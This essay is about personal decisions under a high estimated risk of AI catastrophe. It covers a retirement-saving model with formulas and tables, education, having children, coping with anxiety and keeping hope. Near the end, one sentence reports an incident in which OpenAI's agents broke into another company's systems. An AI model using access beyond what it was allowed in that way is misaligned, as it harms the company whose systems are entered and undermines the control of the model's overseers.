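Suppose a woman earns one unit of income during her working life, saves a share s of it, and lives on her savings in retirement. With probability p, a catastrophe kills her before she retires. Savings earn no interest, and she has no other reason to discount the future. Her wellbeing in each period is the logarithm of what she consumes, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. She chooses s to maximise

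ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(s)

At the best choice, one more dollar would do equal good in either period:

1 / (1 − s) = (1 − p) / s

which gives

s = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

The post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests the simpler rule of multiplying normal savings by the probability of a normal future.

| Chance of dying before retirement | Best share to save | Share under the simpler rule |
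|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 45% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 80% | 17% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |

In this model, people should save somewhat more than the rule implies, as the post's author suspected, and should save nothing only if catastrophe is certain. Poverty in old age is bad enough to be worth insuring against even when reaching old age is unlikely.

The probability in the formula is the chance of dying before retirement, which may be well below someone's p(doom). Ines gives extinction a 5% chance by 2100 but only 1.5% by 2036. If she retires between those dates, she should save between 48.7% and 49.6% of her income, compared with 50% if she ignored AI.

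Saving too little is usually the worse mistake. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and someone saves as if it were 90%, she can expect to live in retirement on a tenth of what she spent while working. Over her working life and retirement together, that mistake is as bad as losing 35% of her consumption. If the risk is 90% and she saves as if it were 20%, the mistake is as bad as losing 26%.

The model also assumes that money keeps its value if she survives. *Rational retirement plans* questions this, arguing that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and make savings useless whether it goes badly or well. If it goes well, the paper argues, a dollar will buy so much that nobody will need many of them. Elon Musk has called saving for retirement irrelevant for the same reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). In the model, a chance that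 everyone becomes rich regardless of savings has the same effect as an equal chance of extinction. A woman who gives doom 5% and abundance 45% should save 33%, just like someone who gives doom 50%. Her pension contributions are therefore weak evidence of her p(doom).

But AI could also make savings more valuable, for example by taking her job long before it makes everyone rich. One commenter on Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, was more careful with money for that reason. The commenter added that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

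### People who stopped saving

*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), the best-known story about AI researchers and pensions, describes a conversation with an alignment researcher at a London party in 2022. He said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, since it is one man's account of his colleagues, and the minimum may still have included some pension. Several people replied to Tobes that they were still contributing to theirs. One suggested that people who work on reducing catastrophic risks could think of their pension as a performance bonus.

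The RAND Corporation's staff planned American nuclear strategy. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says they famously didn't contribute to their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. He thinks that may have been reasonable, given how close the Cold War came to disaster, but those who reached old age would still have needed the money.

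Some people still save but avoid pensions. Dan Hendrycks, whose estimate of the probability of doom has been above 80%, told Marketplace for *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he didn't put money into his retirement account because he wanted to be able to reach it in a disaster. Mowshowitz responds to this kind of worry that an American can empty such an account in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax. After enough years, the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. He also advises against taking on large debts, other than a mortgage, in the hope of never repaying them. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to be ready to repay it if life is still normal then, so the loan doesn't give her much more freedom to spend.

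Many people make smaller changes. A commenter on *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving for retirement but spending more on quality of life, throwing more parties and moving into a career in AI.

### Education, health and children

Education resembles saving, because people pay for it now and benefit later. If a degree's later benefits are worth B and its cost is C, it is worth starting when

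p < 1 − C/B

where p is the chance that catastrophe prevents the benefits. A degree worth twice its cost is a good choice at any risk below 50%. A student who enjoys the course has even more reason to take it, since she gets that benefit whatever happens. For most people, the chance that AI will do the job they are training for probably matters more than the chance of extinction. One worried office worker considered retraining as a nurse but couldn't tell how long it would be before robots took over nursing too. Mowshowitz recommends staying flexible and taking AI into account when choosing a new career, but not abandoning a job yet.

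Staying healthy is worthwhile at almost any estimate of the risk, since exercise and sleep start to help within weeks. Someone who thinks superintelligence might cure ageing has another reason to do so, because she has to be alive to benefit. On Bostrom's assumptions, a person who survived until a successful launch of superintelligence would live another 1,400 years.

Children raise a harder question, because the parents take the risk on someone else's behalf. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who had just taken her children to school when she read AI insiders' warnings of extinction and stopped in the street. Mowshowitz thinks doom is very likely and still advises people to have children. He says he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. This argument works at a high p(doom), but only for people who agree that a short life can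 be worth starting. Someone who thinks that dying at ten is a great loss to a child, and that never being born is no loss at all, could reasonably decide against having one if she thought early death likely. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.

Another essay, written for people who might change their life plans because of AI, starts from Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the risk this century and cuts it to about 2%, because complicated forecasts often fail. The author compares that with an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, about 1%, or from cancer, about 14%. Parents accept these risks for their children, so the author thinks a 2% risk from AI shouldn't stop anyone from starting a family. The comparison is reassuring at 2% but wouldn't be at 50%. As one commenter noticed, much of the essay argues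 that the risk is lower than people think, not that they should keep their plans even if it is high. Dividing by five is also arbitrary, since the future could be unpredictable in ways that make it more dangerous.

### How to feel about it

Mowshowitz thinks a normal life is worth living even if doom is probable and fairly near. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will feel the strain now. If they have given up too much, they may also find it hard to admit they were wrong. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a few weeks and then feels empty. That may not be true of everyone, since some people in Fiske's review chose to enjoy life while they could. But most of Mowshowitz's case still holds if the probability of doom is 90%, provided the date of the catastrophe is uncertain. It would be weaker for someone who was sure everyone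 would die next year.

One essayist argues that people should set their "grim-o-meter", an imagined gauge of how grim they feel, to suit the task at hand rather than the state of the world, so that they can be serious when the work is hard and then enjoy a picnic. Some people feel that a grave situation obliges them to be grim, but the essayist argues that with billions of lives at stake, a meter matched to the world would either stay at its maximum or swing about in response to distant news. This advice is equally good whether someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 90%, because it concerns what moods are useful for. People who follow it must still act on their beliefs when they don't feel grim, which may be difficult for anyone who relies on anxiety to get things done.

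In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, tries to reassure young people worried about AI. If doom has a probability X that they can't control, he advises them to concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Even when people have some control over a danger, he thinks they should take sensible precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then stop thinking about it. He still wants governments and companies to prepare for the worst.

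Readers objected that he couldn't honestly promise they would be OK. In January 2026 he added that he meant the title as both a prediction and a working hypothesis. He predicts that AI will most likely make life much better for nearly everyone, which nobody with a high p(doom) could accept. The working hypothesis is that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, which he thinks makes sense as long as doom isn't close to certain.

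One reader replied that people are right to think about many outcomes that are far less than 50% likely, such as dying of lung cancer from smoking. Barak agreed that people should act on risks they can reduce, so the disagreement is mainly about how much control people have over the risk. An engineer at an AI company has more control than most, and Barak's advice could make it too easy for her to stop thinking about the danger.

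A younger reader, whose objection had little to do with extinction, said they couldn't plan a career when experts disagreed about everything, and resented being comforted by someone whose employer was helping to cause the problem. Barak conceded that he had addressed only some of people's worries, and perhaps not the most important ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the risk above 95%, can't tell himself that he will probably be fine. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* gives three reasons why he copes. He considers going mad at the end of the world a cliché and declines to act it out. He tries to remember that the story is about the world and not about his feelings. He has also decided to stay sane, and avoids telling himself that a breakdown would be natural. None of this depends on a low estimate, but he expects it to help almost nobody else, and he recognises that some mental illness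 needs medication. One commenter pointed out that willpower doesn't solve the problem of a person whose sense of purpose came from leaving something behind, who may stay calm and still have no idea what to do with her life.

Gioino reports that Soares refers to a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis wanted people to be playing tennis, rather than cowering under desks, if the atomic bomb came. Soares would prefer them to be lobbying their governments for treaties. Which approach suits someone depends on whether they can do anything about the danger.

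### Lowering an estimate for comfort

If a high p(doom) makes someone miserable or keeps her awake, it may seem sensible for her to adopt a lower one. Her estimate has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, and in the saving model, underestimating the risk does her little financial harm. If her evidence supports a 50% risk but she plans for 5%, she loses the equivalent of about 5% of her consumption.

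She may not be able to get the benefit. People usually can't believe something just because they want to, and she would probably stop finding comfort in a number once she remembered that she had chosen it for comfort.

Lowering an estimate for comfort also does more harm in public decisions than in private ones. A voter who lowered hers from 10% to 1% to feel better would oppose the $10 trillion pause from the earlier examples, even though her evidence supports it, and millions of such voters could defeat it. And if feelings were a good reason to lower an estimate, an activist who works harder when frightened would have an equally good reason to raise hers. Both estimates would then reflect what each person found useful, and nobody else could use them to judge how dangerous AI is.

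Yudkowsky insists on a "firewall" between what is true and what would be useful to believe, and he describes a way to act without self-deception. When he struggles to get out of bed, he pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture guide his movements. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. Someone with a p(doom) of 80% can likewise plan a holiday for next summer without pretending that she is more likely to be alive for it than she believes.

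It is still fine to feel better after looking at evidence. The content writer's relief at the researchers' median estimate was reasonable because the estimate was new information to her. In a forum thread about fear of dying within five years, one person advised reading the best arguments against such a short timescale. That is good advice for anyone who has read only one side, but they would be deceiving themselves if they stopped reading as soon as they found a number they liked.

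### Changing what one does instead

People can often reduce their distress without changing their estimate of the risk. Tobes describes a doctoral student in machine learning who was horrified by the thought that AI would kill him, and lonely because nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later he had left the programme and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

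There don't seem to be any controlled trials of ways to cope with fear of extinction from AI. The evidence comes from personal stories, which probably overrepresent methods that worked, and from research on other threats.

One commenter who believed that humanity would probably not survive AI said the belief stopped feeling raw after about 18 months and came to feel like an ordinary fact. Another stopped thinking about it for several years, but the anxiety returned when they decided to do something about AI. Avoiding the subject may therefore bring relief only until it comes up again.

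One reader of Ord's book on existential risk had trouble sleeping and didn't know why until a girlfriend suggested that reading it before bed might be the cause. The reader stopped doing so and slept well again, but still thought about AI risk during the day, so limiting exposure needn't mean avoiding the subject. One case can't show that the book caused the insomnia, but anyone can easily try the same experiment.

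**Talking to people.** Tobes found it a relief to tell his family that he was afraid. Therapists are hearing about these fears more often. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Theara Coleman, 2026) cites one in Silicon Valley who says that fears about AI are now a regular part of her working day.

A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI tells others that action is the antidote to anxiety. The volunteer's own anxiety, however, grew over about a year of donating and helping online, and led to a breakdown in the shower. The volunteer then started a local group and was terrified of handing out leaflets, but found that most people were nice and that it was fun. The volunteer now feels anxious when taking action and depressed otherwise, but the anxiety is about presentations rather than the end of the world.

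Research on fear of nuclear war doesn't settle whether taking action helps, since campaigners had better mental health in the German study but worried most in the research Fiske described. Action could make people feel less helpless but also keep the danger constantly on their minds. Working with others on a task that can be finished probably helps more than feeling personally responsible for saving the world, because no amount of work can satisfy that responsibility.

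Mowshowitz warns people against burning themselves out, partly because they will be less useful if a real opportunity comes later. The PauseAI volunteer similarly tells anyone in a crisis to make recovery their top priority because others will carry on the work. This advice is easier to accept for someone who sees herself as one of thousands doing the work than for someone who thinks humanity's future depends on her.

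### Hope when the odds are poor

Hope, like fear, doesn't require a person to think the outcome likely. Someone who puts p(doom) at 95% can reasonably hope that humanity survives.

Hope differs from optimism, which involves thinking that things will probably go well. Suppose two patients join a trial of a drug that works for one person in twenty. Both want to recover, and both know the odds. One keeps her appointments and thinks about what she would do if she got well. The other regards the 5% as not worth thinking about. The first has hope and the second has despaired, though both have the probability right. The hopeful patient would be unreasonable if she sold her house now to pay for a round-the-world trip after her recovery, because she would be treating 5% as if it were close to 100%.

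Hope is easiest to justify when people can improve their chances and hope helps them act. Soares is pessimistic, but Gioino quotes him as saying of the catastrophe, "I don’t think it’s inevitable." Soares even drew hope from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because it showed the public part of what he had been warning about and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm.

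The PauseAI volunteer thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, and describes campaigning as "playing to my outs". In card games, a player's outs are the cards that would still let her win. If she is losing, she should play as if one of them will come, because nothing she does matters if none does. The same reasoning can justify years of work on a treaty with a small chance of success. But it can also tempt a desperate person to take a reckless gamble, such as the race to superintelligence that offered a 30% chance of survival. To know whether the gamble is her best chance, she needs an honest estimate of how likely humanity is to survive without it.
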